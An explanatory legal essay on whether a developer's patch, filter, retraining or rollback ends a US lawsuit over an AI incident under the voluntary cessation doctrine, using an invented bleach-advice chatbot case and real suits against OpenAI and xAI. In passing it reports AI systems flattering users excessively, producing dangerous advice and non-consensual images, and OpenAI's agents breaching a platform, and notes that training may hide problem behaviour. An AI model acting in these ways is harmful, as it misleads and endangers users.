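# Whether a Patch or Model Rollback Closes an AI Incident: The Voluntary Cessation Doctrine and Developers' Fixes

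## What the doctrine covers and how AI developers fix a model

The voluntary cessation doctrine applies in US federal courts when a defendant stops the challenged conduct after someone sues them. The defendant often asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that there is nothing left to forbid. The judge must refuse unless the defendant shows that no one can reasonably expect the conduct to recur.

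The doctrine is much older than today's AI products. Judges use it to decide whether a federal court may still hear a request about the defendant's future conduct, not whether an AI incident (an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure led to harm) is resolved. A court may dismiss a case while the fault is still in the company's model, or decline to dismiss it even after the company has repaired the model completely. Anyone deciding whether a fix closes an incident can still ask, as a judge would, what shows that the behaviour will not come back.

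### The courts' rule in an invented case

Suppose a company sells a chatbot with a feature that writes cleaning instructions for workplaces. One of its instruction sheets recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. Dana, who cleans offices, follows the sheet, breathes the toxic gas and spends a week in hospital. Her employer keeps using the feature, and it keeps recommending dangerous mixtures. Dana sues the company in federal court for her hospital bills and lost wages, and asks the judge to order it to stop supplying such instructions. Three weeks later the company patches the chatbot, which means it makes a change meant to stop the reported behaviour while keeping the product in service. It then asks the judge to dismiss the case.

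Dana has made two requests, and the patch affects only one of them. She wants damages, which are money for harm already done, and the patch does not reduce her hospital bills. She also wants an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something (a preliminary injunction, if it applies while the case is pending). The patch matters to this request because the company can say that it has already done what she wants the judge to order. Justice Stevens, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), knew of no precedent for letting later events that end a claim for an injunction also end a claim for money. Davis and Reaves (2019) rely on the same difference in *The Point Isn't Moot*. They argue that governments can get out of a case by changing course more easily than private defendants can, because governments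 are often immune from the damages claims that would keep the case going.

The company's argument depends on Article III of the US Constitution, which gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as live disputes in which the parties have something at stake. Courts have "no business" deciding legal questions outside such a dispute, as Chief Justice Roberts repeated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.* (2013), a trademark fight between two shoe companies. (Article III does not bind state courts, which have their own versions of these rules, so the same suit can go differently there.)

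The limit applies first on the day the plaintiff files. To have standing under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Laidlaw*, the plaintiff must show that, as of that date, she has a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that it is linked to the defendant's conduct, and that a favourable decision would likely redress it. She must show this separately for each remedy. Dana's week in hospital is enough for damages, but for an injunction she needs to show a future threat, and her past injury alone does not establish one. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had put in a chokehold could sue for money but could not seek an order against the chokehold policy, because he could not show a realistic future threat from it. Dana is better placed because, on the day she files, her employer still uses the feature and it still produces dangerous mixtures. If she had changed jobs the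 week before, she would probably have only a damages claim.

Under the mootness rule, a federal court must dismiss a claim if the dispute ends at any stage after filing. The Congressional Research Service's *Mootness* (2007) gives the example of a white applicant who challenged a public law school's affirmative action policy and was admitted under a trial court's ruling. By the time the Supreme Court took up his case, he had reached his final term and would finish law school regardless of the ruling, so the justices dismissed the case without deciding whether the policy was lawful.

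In that example, time and circumstance ended the dispute, but a problem arises when the defendant ends it. In *Already*, Roberts warned that a defendant could break the law, stop when sued, have the case declared moot, and then resume, repeating the cycle as many times as he liked. Dana's company could switch on a filter, get the case dismissed, switch the filter off when customers complain about unhelpful answers, and wait for the next plaintiff. To prevent this, courts require the defendant to make it "absolutely clear" that the behaviour could not reasonably be expected to recur, which the U.S. Supreme Court calls a "formidable burden".

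Dana had to prove a threat when she filed, but the company now has to prove there is none. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Laidlaw* that, because the burden changes, the same chance of recurrence can be too speculative to start a lawsuit and still be enough to keep one going. It did so partly because the parties have often litigated for years by the time anyone argues about mootness, and abandoning the case may waste more than it saves. The Congressional Research Service adds a reason from an older decision, that the public has an interest in having the legality of a practice settled. The judge does not have to think that the company is scheming. Nor does the company have to confess, because under the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), what matters is "what the defendant can prove about its future conduct".

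If the company fails to carry its burden, the judge can still consider Dana's request for an injunction, but may weigh the patch again in deciding whether to grant it. In *Laidlaw*, for example, environmental groups sued a company over mercury and other pollutants that its wastewater plant released into a South Carolina river. The trial judge imposed a civil penalty of $405,800 but refused an injunction because the company had come into substantial compliance with its permit after the suit began.

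For AI incidents, it is useful to read the doctrine widely enough to cover both a developer who removes a safeguard and a safeguard that fails. The doctrine might seem to suit people better than software, because judges describe a defendant "free to return to his old ways", which suggests a choice, and a chatbot can resume giving bad advice when nobody at the company wants it to. *Laidlaw* largely answers that objection. A treatment plant can exceed its mercury limit without any manager deciding that it should, and the plant in that case exceeded its limit 13 times between the filing of the suit and the trial court's judgment. The justices considered whether the violations could recur, not just whether the company meant to commit more.

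### What a developer can change

The company's evidence can be stronger for some changes than for others. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer builds a product around the model, with its own instructions, safeguards and features. The six common fixes act on different parts of the model and product.

- An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it, and blocks or replaces it if it falls into a forbidden class. The model still produces the recipe for toxic gas, but Dana's employer no longer receives it. Filters are one kind of guardrail, the general word for a safeguard in or around a model that blocks certain requests or outputs.
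- A system-prompt edit changes the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. The company might add a line forbidding any advice to combine cleaning products. This can take minutes and leaves the weights as they were.
- Retraining changes the weights themselves by further training, for instance on correct answers about household chemicals. It can reach the tendency that produced the bad answer, and it can also shift behaviour that nobody complained about.
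- A rollback replaces the current version of the model with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. It removes what the newer version introduced. If the older version also recommended bleach and ammonia, Dana's problem remains.
- Withdrawal of a feature takes away one way of using the model. The company could drop its workplace instruction sheets, though the same model would still answer the same question in an ordinary chat.
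- Retirement ends the service of a model altogether. Customers then move to another model, and someone has to check afresh what that one recommends.

Filters, prompt edits and retraining all count as patches. Developers often combine several fixes, and an announcement that they have "fixed the issue" could refer to any of them.

People outside the company often cannot tell which fix it made. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents, each represented by one news article, and had a language model extract any responses the article reported. They could classify the responses in 6,893 entries. The rest may reflect gaps in press coverage as much as inaction because, as they point out, companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and monitoring changes in unpublished internal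 documents. Newspapers are much more likely to report lawsuits, regulators' orders and settlements. The public record of an incident therefore tends to cover the legal response better than the technical change, even though the technical change bears more directly on whether the incident recurs. Whoever reviews Dana's incident should first ask the company which of the six fixes it made.

### Four meanings of "closed"

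Closure is the decision to treat an incident as resolved and stop work on it. People who announce closure may mean any of four things, and each can be true while the others are false.

The narrowest claim is that the harmful output has stopped. The patched chatbot no longer suggests a dangerous mixture when someone asks for cleaning instructions in many different wordings. Testers can check whether this is true now, but only for the questions they think to ask. Even if it is true, people may still be getting hurt, because printed sheets with the old instructions may still hang in supply cupboards all over the city, and patching the chatbot doesn't change them.

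A stronger claim is that the developer has removed the cause. A filter can stop the output without changing its cause. To make this claim honestly, the developer has to know why the answer appeared. Perhaps the training data contained bad advice from a web forum, or perhaps the system prompt told the model never to refuse a cleaning question. The cause may also lie further back, in a release process where no tester thought to ask about bleach. Retraining alone doesn't show that the cause is gone. Popchanovska and colleagues note that some researchers think training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a widely used method, may hide problematic behaviour while seeming to eliminate it. I would record the cause as removed only if the developer can name it and show what it did about it.

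The company may instead mean that it has compensated the people who were injured. Compensation addresses past harm, and the company can settle with Dana without changing the chatbot, or fix the chatbot completely without paying any of her bills. The company can also easily overstate how much harm it has compensated, since a settlement with the one person who sued does nothing for cleaners who fell ill and never connected their illness with the instruction sheet.

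Finally, "closed" can mean that no authority is still pursuing the incident. Courts, regulators and prosecutors each have their own reasons to stop. A court may stop because it finds the case moot, which can end the case without resolving the underlying legal question. In *Already*, Nike had promised never to bring trademark claims over its competitor's existing shoe designs or close imitations of them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this promise ended the dispute but did not decide whether the trademark was valid. Dana's request for an injunction could likewise become moot if she took a job where nobody uses the chatbot, even if the chatbot had not changed. Conversely, the company in *Laidlaw* reported that it had permanently closed and dismantled the whole facility, but the Supreme Court still sent the case back to the lower courts because the parties disputed what the closure meant for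 future violations and no court had yet examined the question.

Popchanovska and colleagues sort reported responses into categories that separate several of these facts. Restrictions and rollbacks fall in one category, compensation in another, and the actions of courts and regulators in a third, and one incident can carry several labels. The labels do not record whether the company carried out a response or whether it worked, and the researchers warn against reading them that way. An entry that lists a rollback, a settlement and a finished investigation therefore does not show whether the dangerous answers have stopped.

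A court's ruling can sometimes supply part of that missing evidence. If the judge in Dana's case finds that the company has met its burden, the judge has examined the likelihood of recurrence after hearing from an opponent with every reason to challenge the company's proof. That finding deserves more weight than a press release, but it covers only Dana's complaint about cleaning products, not what the same chatbot recommends to someone asking about medicines.

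## Listing the claims a fix could end and dating the fix

An incident reviewer should list the open claims before looking at the fix, because a fix can end one claim and leave the others in place. Dana's claims for her hospital bills and lost wages will survive the patch. The reviewer also has to find out whether the company patched the chatbot before or after she sued, because that date determines who must prove what on her claim for an injunction.

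### Money for harm already done

A company that cannot undo an injury can offer to pay for it, and some companies have argued that the offer alone ends the case. Campbell-Ewald, an advertising agency, had a subcontractor text a Navy recruiting message to more than 100,000 phones. Jose Gomez, who said he had never consented to the message, sued for himself and everyone else who had not consented. The agency offered him $1,503 per message, slightly more than the statutory maximum. It also proposed an injunction against itself but denied liability. Gomez let the offer lapse, and the agency asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot.

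The agency lost in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), which FindLaw reproduces. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that an unaccepted offer has no legal force. Gomez had received nothing and the agency still denied liability, so both sides had as much at stake as on the day he sued. A developer who patches a chatbot and offers Dana a settlement is in the same position until she accepts. The majority did not decide whether the result would change if the defendant deposited the full sum in an account payable to the plaintiff and the court entered judgment for that amount. Even if that works, the claim ends because of the money rather than the patch.

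A claim for a single dollar can also survive a change of policy. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), campus police had twice stopped a student at a public college in Georgia from talking about his religion. He and a second student sued for an injunction and for nominal damages, a token sum courts award for the violation of a right when the plaintiff proves no amount of loss. The college then dropped its speech policies. Both sides agreed this made the injunction request moot, but eight of the nine justices held that the first student could still seek nominal damages because officials had already enforced the policies against him.

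Chief Justice Roberts dissented, objecting that courts would have to give advisory opinions whenever a plaintiff added a request for a dollar. Such a request could have changed the outcome of earlier cases. Howe recalls in *Court revives lawsuit from student seeking nominal damages for free-speech violation* that Justice Barrett asked at the hearing about a challenge to a New York City gun law. The Supreme Court had dismissed that challenge as moot after the city changed its rules, and a Justice Department lawyer agreed that a claim for nominal damages might have kept the case alive.

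The decision is less useful to most people whom a chatbot has put at risk. A plaintiff still needs a completed violation of a legal right, and the justices left open whether the second student, who had only decided not to speak, had suffered one. Negligence, the most obvious claim against a careless developer, requires actual harm, so a cleaner who read the instruction sheet but never mixed the products could not prevent dismissal by asking for a dollar in nominal damages. Nominal damages would help more in a suit against a public agency whose AI system had already violated someone's constitutional rights.

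That leaves requests about the future, such as injunctions, declarations that a practice is unlawful, and court supervision of a company's compliance. A fix can make these moot, but the reviewer should read each one closely because some address harm that past conduct is still causing. Dana could ask the judge to make the company warn every employer that had printed the old sheets. Patching the chatbot would not make that request moot, because the warning would still do some good. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992). The tax authorities already had the tapes the church wanted to keep from them, but a court could still order them to return or destroy their copies.

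### Whether the fix came before the suit

The company has the burden of proof only if it makes the fix after Dana sues. If it makes the fix before she sues, she must show that she still faces a real threat of future harm to have standing to ask for an injunction.

*Los Angeles v. Lyons* shows that mootness and standing are separate inquiries. After Lyons sued over the chokehold, the police authorities suspended most uses of it. The Supreme Court held that this temporary suspension did not make his case moot, but that he lacked standing to seek an injunction because the threat had to be to him personally. If the company's chatbot still endangers cleaners in other cities, that does not by itself give Dana standing to seek an order.

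In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer filed years of overdue reports on hazardous chemicals after an environmental group gave notice that it intended to sue, but before the group filed its suit. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing because it had not alleged that the violations were continuing or likely to happen again, and the civil penalties it sought would have gone to the US Treasury. Justice Scalia wrote that the group could not rely on voluntary cessation instead, because the doctrine's presumption of future injury can keep an existing dispute alive but cannot replace a threat of injury that was missing when the suit began.

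The result can look arbitrary, since a company may face no burden if it fixes its product the day before a suit but a formidable one if it makes the same fix the day after. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, has relied on this difference by arguing that its changes preceded a suit. One can defend the difference by saying that a company that acts unprompted has shown more good faith, but *Steel Co.* does not depend on that, since the manufacturer there knew a suit was coming.

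Software fixes are also harder to date because they can reach different versions of a product on different days. Suppose the company patches its public chatbot on Monday, Dana sues on Wednesday, and the company patches the workplace version on Friday. The company may date its announcement Monday, but on Wednesday Dana's employer is still using a version that recommends dangerous mixtures, so for her the fix comes after the suit. The reviewer should record when the fix reached each version of the product and each group of users.

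A plaintiff can sometimes show a continuing threat even when the company acted before the lawsuit. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that her former boyfriend had harassed her with material he produced using ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, the day before she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She asked for an immediate order, a hearing on a longer one, and early access to evidence in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

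The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her allegation that OpenAI had once before restored the man's access after its own systems had judged him dangerous. A state court heard her case, so it did not have to apply the federal standing rule. In federal court, the same history would be good evidence of a real threat, because a company that has reversed a safeguard once may well do it again. For any fix made before a suit, the reviewer should ask whether the developer has undone a similar fix.

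This limits how often voluntary cessation will matter in AI cases. Developers can edit a system prompt or add a filter within days, while an injured person may need months to find a lawyer and file. No published count seems to exist, but in many incidents the patch will come before the lawsuit, and a federal court will decide the request for an injunction based on standing. Voluntary cessation is more likely to matter when the company wants to keep the disputed feature, perhaps because it earns money. It also matters when a first patch fails, someone sues, and the company tries again.

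When a court dismisses a request because the fix came first, it has found that the plaintiff failed to show a threat. The company has not proved that the fix works, so a reviewer should not cite the ruling as evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

### Public enforcers and state courts

Regulators and attorneys general sue under their own statutes, whose wording can make the date of a fix more or less important. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can ask a federal court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. That wording does not cover violations that have already ended.

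In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the agency accused a drug company of delaying cheaper versions of an antibiotic through 46 filings with regulators and courts between 2006 and 2012. It sued in 2017, almost five years after the last filing and after the company had sold the drug. The agency argued that it needed to show only a reasonable likelihood that the conduct would recur. The federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania disagreed and upheld the dismissal. It held that the agency needs more than an old violation and a vague chance of another to show that a company is "about to violate" the law.

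An AI developer that repaired its product before the agency sued could make the same argument, at least in those three states, whose appeals court binds the trial judges. The fix would also threaten the whole suit if the suit rests on section 13(b) alone. Such a suit contains no claim for past harm, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency cannot obtain money for consumers under that section.

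The agency can still bring a case before its own administrative judges against a company that "has been or is using" an unfair or deceptive practice, wording that covers conduct that has ended. It can also seek money under other provisions when a company has broken certain rules, such as those on children's data. A patch may therefore keep the agency from suing in federal court under section 13(b) without preventing these other actions.

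State enforcers often have broader statutes. Under Florida's consumer protection law, the attorney general can seek an injunction against anyone who "has violated, is violating, or is otherwise likely to violate" it. State courts also apply their own mootness rules. In *Godwin v. State* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court said a case is moot when a ruling can have no actual effect. It added that courts may still decide a moot case if the question has great public importance or is likely to recur, or if the outcome affects a party's rights in other ways.

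The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in the Highlands County circuit court, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the remedies sought as civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and an injunction. Even if OpenAI changed ChatGPT completely, it could still face the claims for money.

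The defendants moved the case to federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back, as Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports. On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes what the state wants:

- OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails.
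- It would have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards.
- It would have to stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is.
- ChatGPT would have to stop using human-like features such as first-person language, and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Each request needs a different fix. OpenAI could edit a system prompt so that ChatGPT no longer refers to itself as "I", but that would affect only the last request. A working age check might satisfy the second. No patch to an existing model can fully satisfy the first, because it concerns models that OpenAI has not yet built. Florida supports that request with past incidents, including a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an attack on the coding service RubyGems. Even if OpenAI has fixed the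 cause of every incident, the state could still argue that the next model needs outside checks.

Florida also relies on OpenAI's public statements in favour of restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," its lawyers wrote in the motion. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, challenged Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. A statement of support is weaker than a fix, since it changes nothing in the product and leaves the company free to change its mind. No ruling on the motion had been reported as of early December 2026.

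### Legal reasons to fix early

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives a company's lawyers less reason to worry that a quick patch will look like an admission of fault. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that step to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. Dana could not tell the jury that the filter the company added three weeks after she sued proves it had been careless. The official notes to the rule give two reasons. People also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault, and the law should not discourage them from making things safer.

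The protection has two gaps that matter for AI products. First, it covers only steps taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If the company added a weak filter in March because another cleaner had complained, and Dana fell ill in April, Rule 407 would not keep evidence of the March filter out of her trial. Developers patch their products often, so many fixes will come after one person's injury and before another's. Second, federal appeals courts have generally declined to apply the rule to repairs by someone who is not a defendant. If Dana sued only the business that sold the instruction-sheet feature, she could probably tell the jury that the separate company that made the model had retrained it.

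A plaintiff can also use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company disputes it. The rule also does not stop her lawyers from demanding documents about the fix before trial, and it does not bind an incident reviewer. A reviewer should ask for the engineering records even if no jury will see them, because a patch may be excellent evidence of the cause even when it is poor proof of blame.

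Legal fees give some defendants a second reason to act early. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but many civil rights statutes let a court order the loser to pay the fees of the "prevailing party". In *Buckhannon Board and Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001), a company that ran assisted-living homes challenged a state fire-safety rule under disability and housing laws. The case became moot when the legislature repealed the rule. The company asked for its fees, arguing that its suit had prompted the repeal. The Supreme Court refused, holding that a plaintiff prevails only if a court has ordered or approved the change, as in a judgment or a consent decree.

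In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended licences over unpaid court fines, and the state repealed the law before trial. The Supreme Court held that the drivers had not prevailed, and so could not recover their lawyers' fees, because a preliminary injunction is temporary and does not finally decide who is right. Justice Jackson, dissenting, argued that the ruling undercut Congress's aim of encouraging lawyers to take civil rights cases. Under the ruling, a city whose police used a faulty face-recognition system could lose a preliminary injunction, abandon the system, and avoid paying the other side's lawyers if the judge then dismissed the case as moot.

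This incentive is weaker than it looks for most AI developers. Dana's negligence claim carries no right to attorney's fees, so the company saves no fees by mooting her request for an injunction. Where a statute does provide for fees, a claim for damages usually keeps the case going, as the *Buckhannon* majority noted. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2021) expects even nominal damages to lead to a demand for fees. An article on the legal publishing site JD Supra therefore advises public bodies facing a well-founded claim for only nominal damages to change the challenged policy and accept a judgment before the fees grow.

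California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, allows fees for some state-law claims when a suit prompts the defendant to change its conduct without a judgment. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004) requires the plaintiff to show that the suit had merit and that she tried to settle the dispute before suing. A fix made in response to such a suit can therefore support a claim for fees that would fail under *Buckhannon*.

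### Sorting the requests in Doe v. X.AI

On 23 January 2026, a South Carolina woman sued xAI in federal court in California because its chatbot, Grok, had turned her photo into a revealing image and posted it on the social network X. In Rios, Drake and Hannaway's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she says that the image stayed up for three days, more than a hundred people saw it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has depicted in this way.

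The table lists her requests in the order she made them. It assumes that, after she sued, xAI introduced a patch that reliably stops Grok from making such images of anyone without consent.

| Request | Could the later patch moot it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Permission to sue on behalf of a class | Not for a class seeking damages. A class seeking only an injunction could lose its purpose. |
| (b) Damages, including punitive damages and sums fixed by statute | No. They concern images that Grok has already made. |
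| (c) The revenue that xAI obtained through the practice | No. xAI already has the money. |
| (d) A declaration and an injunction against the practice, an end to any public nuisance, and an order to identify and pay victims | In part. The patch threatens the ban on future images, but not the order to find and pay past victims. |
| (e) A finding that xAI created a public nuisance | Not while she needs the finding to support a claim for damages. |
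| (f) An order to end the nuisance and prevent its return | In part. The patch bears on its return, but old images may still be online. |
| (g) Court supervision of a permanent injunction | Yes, if the patch moots every request for such an injunction. |
| (h) An injunction protecting the public under California's unfair competition law | Yes, if xAI shows that the practice will not return. |
| (i) Legal fees and costs | Not directly, but she may find them harder to recover without a judgment. A claim for fees cannot keep a moot case alive. |
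| (j) Any other relief that the court finds appropriate | It depends on what she asks for. |

xAI could point to two changes it made before the suit. On 8 January it limited Grok's image features on X to paying users, and on 15 January it announced that Grok would no longer make revealing edits of real people in some locations. Doe alleges that the first change only made users pay for the practice and that the second did nothing to stop it across the United States. If she is right, the threat still existed when she sued on 23 January, and xAI would bear the burden of proof for any later patch. If the January changes had worked, she would have had to show that the threat remained on the day she sued.

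She would also have to show a threat to herself. She says she fears new images and that nothing prevents Grok from making another one of her. Under *Lyons*, xAI could reply that one past image does not make a second likely. Her best answer is probably that her photos are on X, where any user who still has the feature could repeat the request in seconds. If the judge rejected that answer, she would lose her requests for an order against future images without a ruling on whether xAI's fixes work, but her claim for damages would continue.

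## How US courts test a change made after the suit began

If the company fails to prove that its patch has made Dana's request for an injunction moot, she still has to prove that she needs the injunction. The judge may therefore deny it because of the patch, even though the patch did not end her claim.

### Who has to prove what

These two burdens come from an antitrust case. The Clayton Act forbids one person to sit on the boards of two large competing companies. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. W. T. Grant Co* (1953), the government sued a banker named Hancock, who sat on the boards of three pairs of companies, along with the companies themselves. Soon afterwards Hancock resigned from one board in each pair, and the defendants swore that the overlaps had ended and that they did not intend to revive them. The trial judge saw not "the slightest threat" of another violation and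 dismissed the suits.

The justices held that the suits were not moot. Hancock was free to rejoin the boards, and the public had an interest in learning whether the overlaps had been legal. A defendant in a moot case is entitled to dismissal as of right, and the justices did not want to give defendants "such a powerful weapon against public law enforcement" in return for a promise not to repeat the conduct.

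The government still lost its bid for an injunction, which required it to show a "cognizable danger of recurrent violation", more than the mere possibility that keeps a case from becoming moot. The U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether the defendant sincerely intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped the violations and, in some cases, what kind they were. The government argued that Hancock had kept his seats through five years of official attempts to change his mind, had never conceded that holding them was illegal, and had not promised to avoid similar ones. The justices said this might have persuaded them if they had been the trial judge. On appeal, though, the government had to show that the trial judge had no reasonable basis for his decision. It had filed no evidence against the defendants' sworn statements and had told the judge that it did not question their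 truth.

Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, thought the trial judge should have heard more evidence about Lehman Brothers' habits, because one partner's resignations showed little about what the bank would do next. Hancock had once testified that the bank's "traditional practice" was to ask for a board seat when it raised money for a company. The same disagreement could arise over a chatbot. The company may prove that it has fixed the answer about bleach, while Dana argues that the release process that missed this error will miss others. After *Grant*, she would be wise to bring evidence about that process, since the government lost partly for lack of such evidence.

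In *Annette Sheely v. MRI Radiology Network* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, gave the plaintiff a lighter burden than the defendant. She must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that an injunction is necessary, but she doesn't have to show that a recurrence is more likely than not. For example, a judge might reasonably order precautions against a one-in-ten chance of another gas poisoning.

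A reviewer who finds "injunction denied" in a court record should therefore check why the judge denied it. The judge may have examined the fix and found the remaining danger small, or the plaintiff may have offered no evidence, as in *Grant*. The denial is evidence about whether the fix works only if the judge examined the fix.

### What the defendant is still free to do

A city can repeal a rule and pass it again, just as a company can remove a chatbot feature and restore it. In 1976 Mesquite, Texas, agreed to let children aged seven and over use a planned amusement arcade without an adult, although the city usually required unaccompanied customers to be at least 17. It then refused the arcade a licence because the police chief believed that its parent company had criminal connections. A state court found no such connections and ordered the city to issue the licence. Less than a month after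 complying, the city passed an ordinance that restored the age limit of 17 and required the police chief to consider any applicant's "connections with criminal elements".

The arcade sued in federal court, where the trial judge found that phrase unconstitutionally vague. The city deleted it while the case was on appeal. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle, Inc.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the deletion did not make the dispute moot. The city could restore the phrase if the ruling against it were vacated, and had announced that it would. It had already changed its position on the age limit once, obviously in response to losing in state court.

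A plaintiff whose case is not moot gets a decision but can still lose, as the arcade did on its vagueness claim. The justices held that the phrase only told the police chief what to investigate and did not set the standard for granting a licence, so its vagueness did not make it unconstitutional. They sent the dispute about the age limit back to the appeals court.

The company in *Laidlaw* had closed its plant, but the environmental groups pointed out that it still held its permit to discharge waste. When an AI developer withdraws a feature, a judge could similarly ask whether the developer has kept anything that would let it offer the feature again.

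A plaintiff may also worry that a company will replace its product faster than a court can rule. *Laidlaw* mentions a separate exception to mootness for conduct "capable of repetition, yet evading review". Its example is a patient who sued over her confinement in an institution and could continue her suit after being moved to a community programme. The plaintiff usually has to show that the conduct ends too quickly for a court to review and that she is likely to face it again. AI developers often replace a model within a year, while a lawsuit can take several, so Dana might try this argument if the company retired the model she used. The argument would probably fail if the replacement gave the same advice, because the behaviour would then have lasted long enough for a court to review.

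### A promise that ended a case and one that did not

After Already, a smaller competitor, challenged Nike's trademark, Nike met the "formidable burden" by promising "unconditionally and irrevocably" not to sue Already or make any claim or demand against it. The promise also protected Already's distributors and customers.

Nike argued that a promise enforceable in court should exempt it from the voluntary cessation test. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test anyway, but found that the promise met it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court could not imagine a shoe that would infringe the trademark and fall outside the promise. Nike would also find it hard to argue later that such a shoe existed, because courts generally do not let a party win a case on one position and then reverse it.

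Once Nike had shown that its promise not to sue covered everything Already had complained about, Already had to identify something the promise left out. The justices thought it fair to expect Already to describe a planned shoe that Nike could still challenge, because only Already knew its business plans. Already's president said only that the company planned new and modified lines.

This part of the reasoning would help Dana more than it helped Already. An AI developer knows far more than its users about why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer and what the company changed. If courts expect evidence from the side that has it, they should expect the developer to explain the fault and the fix. They could also fairly expect Dana to say how she or her employer will use the chatbot, since she knows more about that than the company does.

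Four of the nine justices worried that other companies would copy Nike's tactic. In a separate opinion described in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, Justice Kennedy warned lower courts not to treat such promises "as an automatic means" of ending a case. He wanted the trademark owner to make a substantial showing that neither the remaining litigation nor any threat hidden in the promise would disrupt its competitor's business.

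The FBI's promise to Yonas Fikre covered much less. Fikre, a US citizen, says two FBI agents told him at the US embassy in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List. According to his complaint, they offered to help get him off the list if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and he refused. He says authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained and questioned him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013, as Howe (2024) recounts in *Supreme Court rules no-fly list dispute can go forward*.

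In 2016 the government took Fikre off the No Fly List and asked the trial judge to dismiss his case. It later added a declaration that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The trial judge twice found the case moot, and the appeals court disagreed both times. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the appeals court. It reasoned that the declaration might mean nothing Fikre had already done would put him back on the list, but did not rule out relisting him if he did the same or similar things again. The government had also not said why it had listed him.

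The government also argued that Fikre was unlikely to be relisted because he had been off the list since 2016 and had presumably mixed freely with other members of his faith. The justices replied that a defendant's guesses about what the plaintiff has been doing cannot replace an assurance about what the defendant will do. If Fikre had not repeated the conduct that concerned the FBI, his eight years off the list would not show how the FBI would react if he did.

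An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating an absence of complaints as proof of a fix. Suppose Dana's company receives no reports of dangerous cleaning advice for six months after the patch. That is reassuring if thousands of people asked about cleaning products during that time. But if the company also removed cleaning from its list of suggested topics, perhaps hardly anyone asked. A reviewer should find out how often users asked the kind of question that led to the harm before counting the lack of reports as evidence.

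A company can also lose a mootness argument if it keeps the option of reversing its change. Norwegian Cruise Line won a preliminary injunction against a Florida law that barred companies from requiring customers to prove they had been vaccinated. It later dropped its vaccination rules and argued that the state's appeal was moot. The Eleventh Circuit (2022) refused to dismiss the appeal. *Mootness Dismissal Defendants Appeal of Injunction*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, explains that Norwegian had kept the discretion to bring the rules back on particular cruises and had not shown that their removal was permanent. A developer that announces it has "paused" a feature would probably fail for the same reason.

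*Fikre* does not require a defendant to disown its earlier conduct, because disowning it does not show whether it will recur. A company can sincerely regret a dangerous answer without knowing how to prevent another, or it can deny all blame and still shut down the product permanently. A developer facing damages claims will rarely admit fault, but it can still prove that its fix works.

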